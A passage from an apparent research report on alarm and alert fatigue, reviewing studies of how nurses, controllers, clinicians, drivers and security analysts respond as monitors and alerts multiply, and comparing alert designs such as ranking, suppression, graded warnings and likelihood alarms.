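A controller can check the radar display to decide whether an alert is true. Manzey and colleagues tested how much being able to check matters in four laboratory experiments with 256 people. Participants did a quality-control task with an alarm while also doing other work. The researchers varied how often faults occurred so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

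In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. When half or fewer were true, most people left many of them unanswered. In the second, participants could look at the underlying data, which took time from another task, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. Making the check more laborious did not remove this benefit, but adding another task affected it.

Checking probably helps because a person no longer has to choose between trusting an alarm and ignoring it. The controllers were also already following the traffic, so they could often tell at once whether an alert was true. The students with the difficult gauge could check too, but they needed an extra second or more. That delay matters little when a controller has a minute to spare, but it is too long when a driver is about to hit a car.

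Expertise may also help least when an alert is most needed. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received. Such conflicts were also harder for them to notice themselves.

Even an accurate second monitor could have a similar effect, because it adds alerts to check and leaves less time for each one. Someone who checks every alert from one monitor may have to guess when there are two, and would then be more like the people in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment than those in the second.

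### Distrust that spreads to other monitors

People often judge a group of monitors together. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control Phase 2*, describe experiments by Rice and others in which people used up to eight automated aids. When one aid made errors, people quickly began to lose trust in the others, even though those made none. The researchers call this effect system-wide trust failure, and both false alarms and misses caused it.

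An invented example shows how much this could matter. In a control room, monitor A raises 50 alerts a month, 40 of them true. The managers add monitor B, which watches for a different hazard and raises 450 alerts a month, 45 of them true. Suppose the operator cannot check alerts and matches their response rate to the share that are true.

| | True alerts from A answered | True alerts from B answered | Total |
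|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 32 of 40 | – | 32 |
| A and B, judged separately | 32 of 40 | 4 or 5 of 45 | about 36 |
| A and B, judged together | about 7 of 40 | about 8 of 45 | about 14 |

The operator judges the monitors together, finds them right 17% of the time, and so responds to 17% of all alerts. Monitor A works as well as before, but the operator responds to the hazards it detects only about a fifth as often. The example is extreme because it assumes that the operator doesn't distinguish between the two monitors, whereas the people in the experiments may have lost only some of their trust in the good aids.

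Distrusting one monitor because another gave false alerts can be reasonable. If two monitors use the same sensor or come from the same manufacturer, a fault in one is evidence that the other may be faulty too. But to know when to stop generalising, people would need to keep track of each monitor's record, and they can only do this if they know which monitor raised each alert. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic alerts in West Africa, raises the concern that controllers might come to disregard other warnings that sound the same as false conflict alerts.

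### Checking less because someone else checks

A second monitor also makes a hazard less likely when no alert sounds. With one collision sensor, 10 of the 9,415 silent events were hazards, compared with 1 of 8,936 with two independent sensors. The driver therefore has good reason to stop looking, and the formula from the first section shows when stopping does harm.

Suppose the driver responds properly to 90% of true alerts and notices half of the hazards that trigger no alert. With one sensor, 86% of hazards get a proper response. With two independent sensors, 89% do even if the driver stops looking for hazards, because the sensors together miss so few. But if the sensors often miss the same hazards, so that together they flag only 92%, the second sensor's benefit disappears when the share of unflagged hazards the driver notices falls from 50% to 40%.

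This assumes that a driver who has stopped looking responds to alerts as well as before. They may need longer to find the hazard, so the loss could be greater.

In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, pilots relied more on the two-level alert when it missed fewer conflicts. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, students whose aid missed most failures caught 95% of the ones it missed, because they knew that its silence meant little. People are therefore most likely to check carelessly when a monitor seldom misses anything. Such a monitor also gives them the least practice at catching its misses.

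People can rely on each other in the same way. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. For *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people to clap and shout as loudly as they could. Each person made less noise in a group than alone, even when they only believed that others were joining in.

Suppose one inspector finds 80% of faults. Two inspectors who work independently and just as hard would find 96% between them. If each eases off because the other is there, the pair does worse than the single inspector only when each finds fewer than about 55%. Loafing would therefore have to be severe to make the second inspector harmful, but a much smaller drop would still lose most of the benefit. The two will also often overlook the same difficult faults, which reduces the benefit further.

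In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs of people with people working alone, all using an automated aid to watch for hazards. The pairs were as likely as the individuals to overlook problems that the aid had failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Each member of a pair may have made less effort because the other was there, or both may have trusted the aid for the same reasons. Either way, an organisation that counted the second person as an independent check would have overestimated its protection.

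The air traffic controllers seem to have kept checking the traffic, since they often acted before the alert. They direct the aircraft whether or not an alert sounds, so watching the traffic is already their main task. Someone whose job begins when a monitor raises an alert has much less reason to look beforehand, and may be unable to see the situation until then.

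## Repetition and volume in hospitals, control rooms and security teams

Nurses, plant operators and security analysts can receive hundreds of alerts in a shift, often about things they cannot see until they go and look. Even if they trust their monitors, their response may weaken because they habituate to a repeated sound or message, or because they have too little time for all the alerts they receive.

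Suppose a security analyst needs three minutes to check an alert properly, and so can check 20 an hour. One detection tool raises 15 alerts an hour, and the analyst checks them all. A second tool brings the total to 30. At least a third of the alerts must now go unchecked or get less than three minutes, even if the analyst's attention hasn't declined.

### How to tell habituation from lack of time

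The response rate falls in both cases, but other changes should affect it differently.

| Change | If people habituate | If people lack time |
|---|---|---|
| The same alert repeats at a slow, steady rate | Response weakens | Response holds |
| Many unfamiliar alerts arrive at once | Response holds at first | Response weakens at once |
| The alert changes its look or sound | Response recovers | No change |
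| A colleague takes half of the alerts | Little immediate change | Response recovers at once |

To separate the effects of repetition and volume, a researcher would need to know when each alert arrived, what else the person was doing, and how often that person had already received the same alert. The researcher would also need to know which alerts were true, to rule out distrust learned from false alerts. Few studies outside the laboratory have all this information.

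### Alarm counts in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a study that recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and about 66 patients on an average day. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms in those 31 days.

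Most of these were silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or one every 7.7 minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one from their beds about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even alarms for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, were false 67% of the time. But one patient produced 45% of the alarms, so the overall false-alarm figure depends heavily on that person. The patient's heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal in six of the seven available recordings, and the monitor kept missing beats that were clear in the seventh.

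Another patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat, which the monitor reported 15,296 times. It also raised 15,433 alarms for a fast heart rate, because the patient's usual rate was about the same as the alarm limit. Together, the two alarms went off more than 200 times an hour for six days about one unchanged condition. If they all sounded, as the default settings imply, this patient accounted for about 8% of the audible alarms in all five units. A nurse could have silenced the first alarm and raised the limit for the second.

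Serious events were rare. Monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. There were about 380,000 other audible alarms that month, some of which also needed action.

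Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not responses, so their figures don't show whether staff became less responsive. They also describe a 2010 death at another hospital, where a patient's monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. The staff might instead have been busy elsewhere, or might have heard the alarms and forgotten them, as some drivers did minutes after reacting to an alert.

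The count also covers only one kind of device. How many alarms other devices add depends on the unit. In a coronary care unit, Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms in 40 hours, 227 from patient monitors and 199 (47%) from equipment such as infusion pumps and ventilators. In a newborn unit, *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* attributes 75% of 751 audible alarms to the vital-sign monitor, which leaves only a quarter from other sources. These figures count alarms by source and do not measure how the number of sources affected the staff.

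### Nurses who come later when a patient's alarms repeat

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms (false or requiring no action) that the same child's equipment had raised in the previous two hours.

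| Unit | Recent non-actionable alarms | Critical alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

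In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 or more recent alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. In a statistical model fitted to all the response times, the increase was 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

Habituation would produce this pattern, but there are other good explanations. A child who sets off many alarms may also need more care, which leaves the nurse with less time. Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload or illness because their sample was too small. They also did not count alarms from a nurse's other patients, although *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes how intensive care nurses often have to choose between simultaneous alarms from different patients.

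The nurses may also have waited because of what they had just seen, such as a child kicking off a sensor. Only 12.9% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward were actionable, so learned distrust could have slowed the nurses without any habituation. Many alarms also end before anyone could arrive. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from a device that measures oxygen and pulse, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less.

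Most clinical alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse outside the room could not tell from the message whether a loose sensor or a failing heart had set off the alarm.

Bonafide's team then ran a larger study on a ward, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video, which let them consider several factors together. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours was no longer associated with response time. Responses became about 15% slower with each hour of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. Nurses with only one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the others.

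AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), gives an average response time of more than 10 minutes and a share of actionable alarms under 1%. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) also lists the severity of the patient's condition and physical and mental fatigue among the influences on response time.

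The larger study makes workload and general tiredness more likely explanations than habituation to one patient's recent alarms. It doesn't rule out habituation over a whole shift, because a nurse in the eighth hour has both worked longer and heard more alarms. Neither study varied the number of devices. Both examined the number of alarms, along with anything else that changed as alarms increased.

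In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) used video and a questionnaire to study how nurses responded to both devices in a newborn unit with private rooms. But to estimate the effect of the second device, they would have needed to compare similar babies with and without a ventilator, which is difficult because babies on ventilators are usually sicker.

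### Newer hospital studies

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of records, with 396,011 monitor alarms logged in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds.

Staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them, but the difference for high-severity alarms was tiny. Confirmation took one second longer with an extra 128 alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but with only an extra 4.8 an hour for low-severity ones. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship is linear, doubling that rate would delay confirmation by about one second for high-severity alarms and about 25 seconds for low-severity ones.

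Staff seem to have kept up their response to urgent alarms by leaving minor ones longer, which is sensible when time is short. General habituation to alarm sounds should have slowed responses to both. However, staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, and an hour with many alarms is probably busy in other ways. The study compares alarm rates and does not isolate the effect of adding a monitor.

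Nurses' own reports provide little evidence that alarm fatigue builds up slowly. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not have significantly higher fatigue scores than those who worked fewer. But the sample was small, the questionnaire did not measure response times, and nurses may habituate so quickly that eight days a month is enough.

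Giving ward patients wearable sensors may be the closest hospitals come to adding a monitor. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from such sensors. Thirty reported mostly negative effects on staff, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some wards turned the alarms off or avoided using them because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses.

A review that counts studies cannot measure how large the harm was. The wearables also brought their own alerts, many of them false, so the effect of adding a source cannot be separated from the effect of adding alerts. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no good estimate of how strongly alarm load affects alarm fatigue, although most people in the field accept that it does.

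### Reminders and drug alerts in primary care

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) directly compared overload and habituation as explanations for alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. The clinicians had received almost 1.3 million software reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

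The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients or held more visits did not accept fewer reminders.

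To test habituation over time, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they first appeared. Only one, for flu vaccines in patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues concluded that their results supported overload from complex work and uninformative alerts as an explanation for alert fatigue, but not habituation or workload in general.

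Both negative findings are weaker than they seem. The study measured workload in yearly totals, which show how much a clinician worked but not how rushed they were. A doctor who worked two hectic days a week would appear to have a light workload. The people who received the new reminders were also already getting more than 4,000 a year from the same software. They may have habituated to its messages before the study began, in which case their response to a new reminder would start low and stay low.

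Ancker and colleagues describe other work that did find a decline. Embi and Leonard (2012) followed alerts prompting doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. This decline could have causes other than habituation. For instance, doctors may have referred their most suitable patients early.

The association with repeated reminders may also arise because low acceptance causes repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder for an overdue test, the test stays overdue and the reminder may come back at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders could therefore receive more repeats, and more reminders per visit, even if repetition doesn't affect whether they accept them.

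Clinicians' responses to the repeats suggest that many were sticking to an earlier decision. After overriding a reminder once, they overrode later copies 87.9% of the time. After accepting it once, they overrode later copies 51.9% of the time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who has decided that a drug interaction is acceptable for a patient has little reason to reconsider at every prescription renewal, so repeated overrides may reflect consistency rather than fatigue.

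But rejection of the repeats themselves would not easily explain the whole association. At the median, 26% of reminders were repeats. If a clinician rejected every repeat and treated all other reminders as before, a five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats would lower overall acceptance by about 7%, compared with the observed 10%. Clinicians in fact accepted many repeats, so the expected drop is even smaller. Either the repeats made clinicians less receptive to other reminders, or the clinicians who received more repeats differed in some other way.

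The same records also show no sign that one kind of alert weakens the response to another, though this is a rough test. Each additional drug alert per visit was associated with a 91% higher rate of accepting reminders. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 49% higher rate of accepting drug alerts, although clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall.

Ancker and colleagues suspect that the first of these results reflects something they did not measure, such as how many drugs patients take. That is likely, since extra alerts of another kind can hardly make a reminder almost twice as persuasive. Still, the results show no sign that fatigue spread between the two kinds of alert. Both kinds came from the same software, so the study compares types of alert more than separate monitors.

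Studies disagree about the effects of alert volume. Ancker and colleagues cite a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that people overrode. They also describe a study of drug alerts by Miller and colleagues (2011), in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. That result is more relevant to safety because experts judged whether each override was appropriate. In a trial of public health messages by Baseman and colleagues (2013), each additional message per week lowered the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%, although recalling a message is different from acting on it.

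Poor timing can also lead to dismissals that look like fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied appeared at that moment. Another participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them, but that clinician would probably look fatigued in a log of dismissed alerts.

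### Security warnings that people stop seeing

Computer security warnings allow a cleaner test of habituation, because researchers can repeatedly show the same warning to someone who has plenty of time. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues did this while scanning people's brains in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling as they saw it again.

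People need less effort to recognise a familiar picture, just as a doctor may need only two seconds to dismiss a familiar drug alert, so a weaker brain response does not by itself mean a worse decision. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined a brain-imaging experiment with one that measured behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers scanned people and tracked their eyes as they viewed warnings on each day of a working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. In another experiment, people installed apps on their own phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the access each app requested. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed. In both experiments, the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

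Habituation explains these results better than lack of time does. A warning that changes its appearance takes at least as long to read as one that stays the same, so people short of time should not have responded better to it. Partial recovery overnight is also typical of habituation, although rest could restore attention in other ways. The experiments isolate repetition and appearance using one kind of warning, so they do not test the effect of adding a source.

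In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), the same group examined whether people who had habituated to routine software notifications would also pay less attention to a security warning. They found that habituation could carry over when the two resembled each other. A second monitor that sends frequent, similar-looking messages could therefore weaken the response to the first, even if it never raises a false alarm.

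### An alarm flood at an oil refinery

The clearest cases of people having too little time come from control rooms, where bursts of alarms can arrive faster than operators can deal with them. Such a burst is called an alarm flood, and a common industry threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and the operators tried to keep one of its units running. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), a guidance sheet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), records that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

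That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm and faced more than 12 times the flood threshold. Nobody can read an alarm, find its cause and act on it in five seconds, so there is no need to assume that the operators had habituated or lost trust.

The operators needed to find a closed valve. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not drain out, and it eventually overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the refinery's flare. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE's summary of its investigation, the control system showed the valve as open. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, so operators could not see in one place that more liquid was entering a part of the plant than leaving it.

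The flood of alarms therefore took time away from looking for the fault and buried any useful alarm among hundreds of others. As with the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX, one disturbance set off many alarms, which could look like many separate problems. The refinery had the same number of sensors that morning as before, but more of them raised an alarm at once.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, because even an operator with time to check the valve would have seen it shown as open. But the operators could have made the plant safe without finding the valve, by shutting the unit down. HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures, along with poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed. One accident cannot show how much each of these contributed, but this one does show that operators can receive a large number of alarms and still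 not learn from them that they should shut down.

### Security teams with several detection tools

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its analysts receive alerts from several detection tools, usually through software that collects them in one place. They are among the clearest examples of people warned by several monitors, but there is much less evidence about how they respond than about how nurses do. Companies that sell security products often publish figures for how many alerts analysts ignore. Many don't explain how they chose the people they surveyed or what they counted as ignored, so those figures can't support an estimate.

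Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners described very high rates of false alarms, which they had to check by hand. But many of these were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected something unusual, such as a large file transfer, that the analyst knew or discovered was legitimate. Under this report's definitions, those are nuisance alerts, not false alarms.

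A more accurate detector would remove false alarms but still flag the large transfer. To avoid flagging it, the tool would need information about what is normal for that organisation, which analysts often know from experience. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that more interpretable and meaningful alarms would reduce burnout and help analysts decide faster.

The percentage in the paper's title comes from practitioners' accounts, not from a count of alarms. People may remember a frustrating week better than a typical one, and those who find alarms a serious problem may be more willing to talk about them. Interviews are good evidence of why analysts dismiss an alarm, but they cannot show how much more often an analyst misses a real attack when the number of alarms doubles.

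Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) had 12 analysts on a security team assess real alarms from their own centre. This is much more realistic than judging invented alarms, because the analysts can use what they know about their own network. But a study of 12 people in one centre cannot give a reliable estimate of how the response changes with the number of alarms or tools, particularly if serious attacks are rare.

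None of these studies separates the number of tools from the number of alerts. To do that, a centre could give two similar groups of analysts the same alerts, with some simulated attacks hidden among them. One group would use a single tool and the other would use several. A second comparison could keep the tools fixed and double the alerts. Missed attacks that clustered in the busiest minutes would suggest lack of time, while misses that became more common over the weeks at a steady workload would suggest habituation.

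Centres may struggle to notice the problem without such a test. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed managers and analysts and found disagreements between them that could make a centre less effective. If managers choose the tools while analysts deal with the alerts, a manager may see the extra attacks a new tool can detect but not the alerts analysts now have less time to check.

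## Ways of presenting several alerts that keep people responding

A security centre can keep all of its detection tools and still change how their alerts reach analysts. It might merge and rank the alerts, hide those caused by a known fault, or show how likely each one is to be true. These changes address different causes of a weaker response, but most make some real hazards easier to miss.

### One queue, ranked by urgency

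Merging the alerts from several monitors gives the person one place to look. In the driving experiments, one screen probably led to faster recognition than two, although one alarm sound worked no better than four. But merging doesn't reduce the number of alerts, so people who didn't have enough time to handle them still won't.

Ranking helps them spend that time better. The security analyst in the earlier example could check 20 alerts an hour and received 30. Suppose 15 of the 300 alerts that arrive in ten hours are real attacks. An analyst who checks 200 alerts at random finds about 10 attacks. If a ranking puts 14 of the attacks in the top 200, the analyst finds 14 in the same time. But the analyst will never check the remaining attack, or any later attack that the ranking misjudges in the same way. Checking a few alerts from the bottom of the list each hour would reveal such mistakes.

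The ranking also needs a single scale shared by all the monitors. If each monitor's maker decides what "critical" means, the monitor with the loosest definition will fill the top of the list. Ruskin and colleagues drew up a common scale for air traffic controllers after studying 370 incident reports and interviewing former controllers. Its top level is for immediate danger, such as two aircraft about to pass too close to each other, and the next is for conflicts that will soon need action. The lower levels cover information that may need no action and equipment faults such as a radar outage. The scale was a basis for a design handbook, and the researchers had not yet tested whether controllers respond better with it.

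Staff in the Swedish emergency departments kept answering urgent alarms promptly and seem to have used severity levels in this way, but the study had no comparison group without levels.

### Hiding alerts that follow from a known fault

When a pump stops, the flow and pressure downstream may fall and the temperature may rise, which can set off three more alarms. A suppression rule hides these once the system has reported the stopped pump. The operator then gets one alarm, for the stopped pump, instead of four that could look like separate problems.

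The same rule can hide a second fault. If a pipe downstream is also leaking, low pressure may be the only sign, and the rule silences that alarm. If the pump is stopped 1% of the time and leaks happen independently, the rule will hide only one leak in a hundred. But faults often share a cause. If heavy vibration stops the pump and cracks the pipe, the rule will hide the resulting leak.

A safer rule hides an alarm only while the first fault fully explains it. The low-pressure alarm would sound if the pressure fell further than a stopped pump could cause, or stayed low after the pump restarted. Engineers would have to work out those limits for every combination of faults and update them whenever the plant changed. They would also need a reliable way to identify the first fault. On the 737 MAX flights, none of the alerts identified the bad sensor, so such a rule could not have linked the other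 alerts to a known fault.

People may also want to suppress alerts about hazards they are already dealing with. Ruskin and colleagues point out that US air traffic controllers have no way to mark a conflict as handled, which would let the system withhold the alert while it kept monitoring in the background. This could remove many redundant alerts, because controllers often act before the alert sounds. But the controller would still need the alert if the pilot misheard the instruction, so the system would have to sound it when the aircraft failed to turn, while there was still time to act.

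Engineers could test either kind of suppression by replaying past faults in a simulator, adding a second fault to some of them, and counting how often operators missed it. A test with only one fault at a time would show the benefit of suppression but not the risk that operators miss a second fault.

### Graded collision warnings

A graded alert gets stronger as the danger grows, whereas a single-stage alert sounds only when the danger passes one threshold. Grading might make alert fatigue worse because it adds mild alerts.

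In *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*, Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004) compared single-stage and graded warnings in a simulator with 40 drivers. The drivers followed a car at 55 mph while sorting spoken emails, and the car braked 21 times over three 15-minute drives. Half the drivers had the single-stage warning, which responded only to the three severe braking events, and the other half had the graded warning, which responded to all 21. Within each half, ten drivers heard the warning and ten felt it as a vibration in the seat.

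One alert in three was true in both groups, but the graded warning gave seven times as many alerts. It also had more distinct signals.

Only the last braking event put drivers on course for a crash. Seven of the 20 drivers with the single-stage warning hit the car ahead, compared with three of the 20 with the graded warning. The difference is promising but could be due to chance (p = 0.144). Lee and colleagues also estimated how many seconds each driver was from a collision at the closest point. The graded warning increased this margin by only 0.03 seconds on average over all events, but by much more when the car ahead braked severely and the driver had to respond.

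The graded warning's advantage may come from its timing, since it gave an early sign that the gap was closing. A single-stage warning with a lower threshold might have done the same, but the experiment did not include one, so it cannot separate the benefit of grading from that of an earlier alert.

Lee and colleagues also report fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance alarms with the graded warning, but the evidence is weak. Drivers braked in 7 of 276 harmless events with the graded warning and in 14 of 280 with the single-stage warning, a difference that chance could explain. The single-stage warning also sounded in at most 40 of its 280 events, so those drivers were mostly reacting to the car ahead rather than to an alert.

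A clearer difference was that drivers with the graded warning eased off the accelerator in 89% of harmless events, compared with 54% for those with the single-stage warning. Lee and colleagues consider this sensible caution. It also suggests that the drivers were still responding to mild alerts, but 45 minutes is a short time to grow tired of them.

In a second experiment, 20 drivers tried all four versions and ranked them, with 4 as the highest rank.

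| Warning | Average rank for trust | Average rank for annoyance |
|---|---|---|
| Graded vibration | 3.06 | 2.00 |
| Single-stage vibration | 2.75 | 2.06 |
| Graded sound | 2.13 | 2.88 |
| Single-stage sound | 2.06 | 3.31 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted graded warnings more, but drivers seem to have cared more about vibration than about grading. Graded vibration ranked significantly above both sounds, but the graded and ungraded versions did not differ significantly for either vibration or sound. The extra alerts did not make the graded versions more annoying.

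### Alarms that show how likely the hazard is

A likelihood alarm shows how strong the evidence for a hazard is, usually with a red "alarm" when it is strong and an amber "warning" when it is weaker. A graded collision warning instead shows how serious or close the danger is. Likelihood alarms are meant to reduce the cry-wolf effect by letting people keep trusting the well-founded alerts while doubting the others.

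Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood displays in 1988 with only four participants, who did a tracking task while an automated monitor helped them decide whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. The researchers concluded that the displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the displays improved decisions about the signal when tracking was difficult, but did not improve tracking.

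Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test in which 60 people managed orders for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. Two versions of the system flagged the same 68 containers. One version gave them all a red alarm. The other gave 52 an amber warning and 16 a red alarm, and 14 of those red alarms were true.

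When people could not check the contents, they acted on about two thirds of the ordinary alarms. With the likelihood version, they acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. The signal detection model implies that about 29 of the 68 alerts were true, which allows a rough estimate of the source of the improvement.

| | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
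|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on, of about 29 | 19 or 20 | 18 or 19 |
| False alerts acted on, of about 39 | 26 or 27 | 13 or 14 |

By this estimate, the likelihood alarm halved the needless repairs but did not help people catch more faults. About half of the faults the system flagged had only an amber warning. People ignored most of those warnings, so the cry-wolf effect now applied to them instead of to the alarms.

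Wiczorek and Manzey deducted two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so it made sense to ignore amber warnings, most of which were false. Ignoring such warnings might be disastrous if a missed hazard could kill someone.

Another group of participants could open a picture of each container to check it. They made equally few errors with both alarms, but had more time for their other task with the likelihood alarm. They checked 92% of alerts from the ordinary alarm. With the likelihood alarm, they checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the other red alarms at once.

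Raising an alarm's threshold may work better than adding more warning stages. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared an ordinary alarm with three-stage and four-stage versions. A later experiment by the same group added an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. This alarm missed more faults on its own, but it was right 69% of the time, up from 43%. People acted on every alarm it gave, and the person and alarm together missed fewer faults than with any other version.

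This fits the break-even calculation for a second monitor. In the bell-curve model, the strict alarm flagged about 22 of 30 faults and the looser one about 29, so the strict alarm gets more real faults repaired if people act on fewer than about 76% of the looser alarm's true alerts. The participants could not check an alarm, and a miss was again no worse than a needless repair, so the result may not hold where people can check or where misses are much worse.

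Other experiments found no benefit from likelihood information. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, pilots' tracking error with the high threshold was about 7% worse with a three-level traffic alert than with a two-level one, although the researchers had expected the three-level alert to improve tracking. The middle level marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, the hardest cases to judge, so it may have prompted pilots to check the traffic display without helping them judge those cases.

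In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) had people judge whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave its confidence as a number, a likelihood ratio, a rating or a phrase. People did about equally well with each format, but much worse than if they had combined the aid's judgment with their own efficiently. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis, also found similar performance with graded judgments and two-way verdicts.

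In Zhou's baggage experiment, the likelihood alarm did worse than an ordinary alarm only with the most reliable aid. There was no significant difference with the two less reliable aids. The most reliable aid gave the less certain "warning" for only 7 bags in 100, so the extra message could add little. The result is also fragile because Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains the exclusion of only one.

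People in all three tasks could see the evidence themselves. Likelihood information seems most useful when people can't see it, or when checking takes time they need for something else.

### Severity tiers for drug alerts

Prescribing software can sort drug-interaction alerts into tiers by severity, so that a dangerous combination looks different from a minor one or interrupts the doctor more forcefully. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared a hospital that used tiers with one that did not. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

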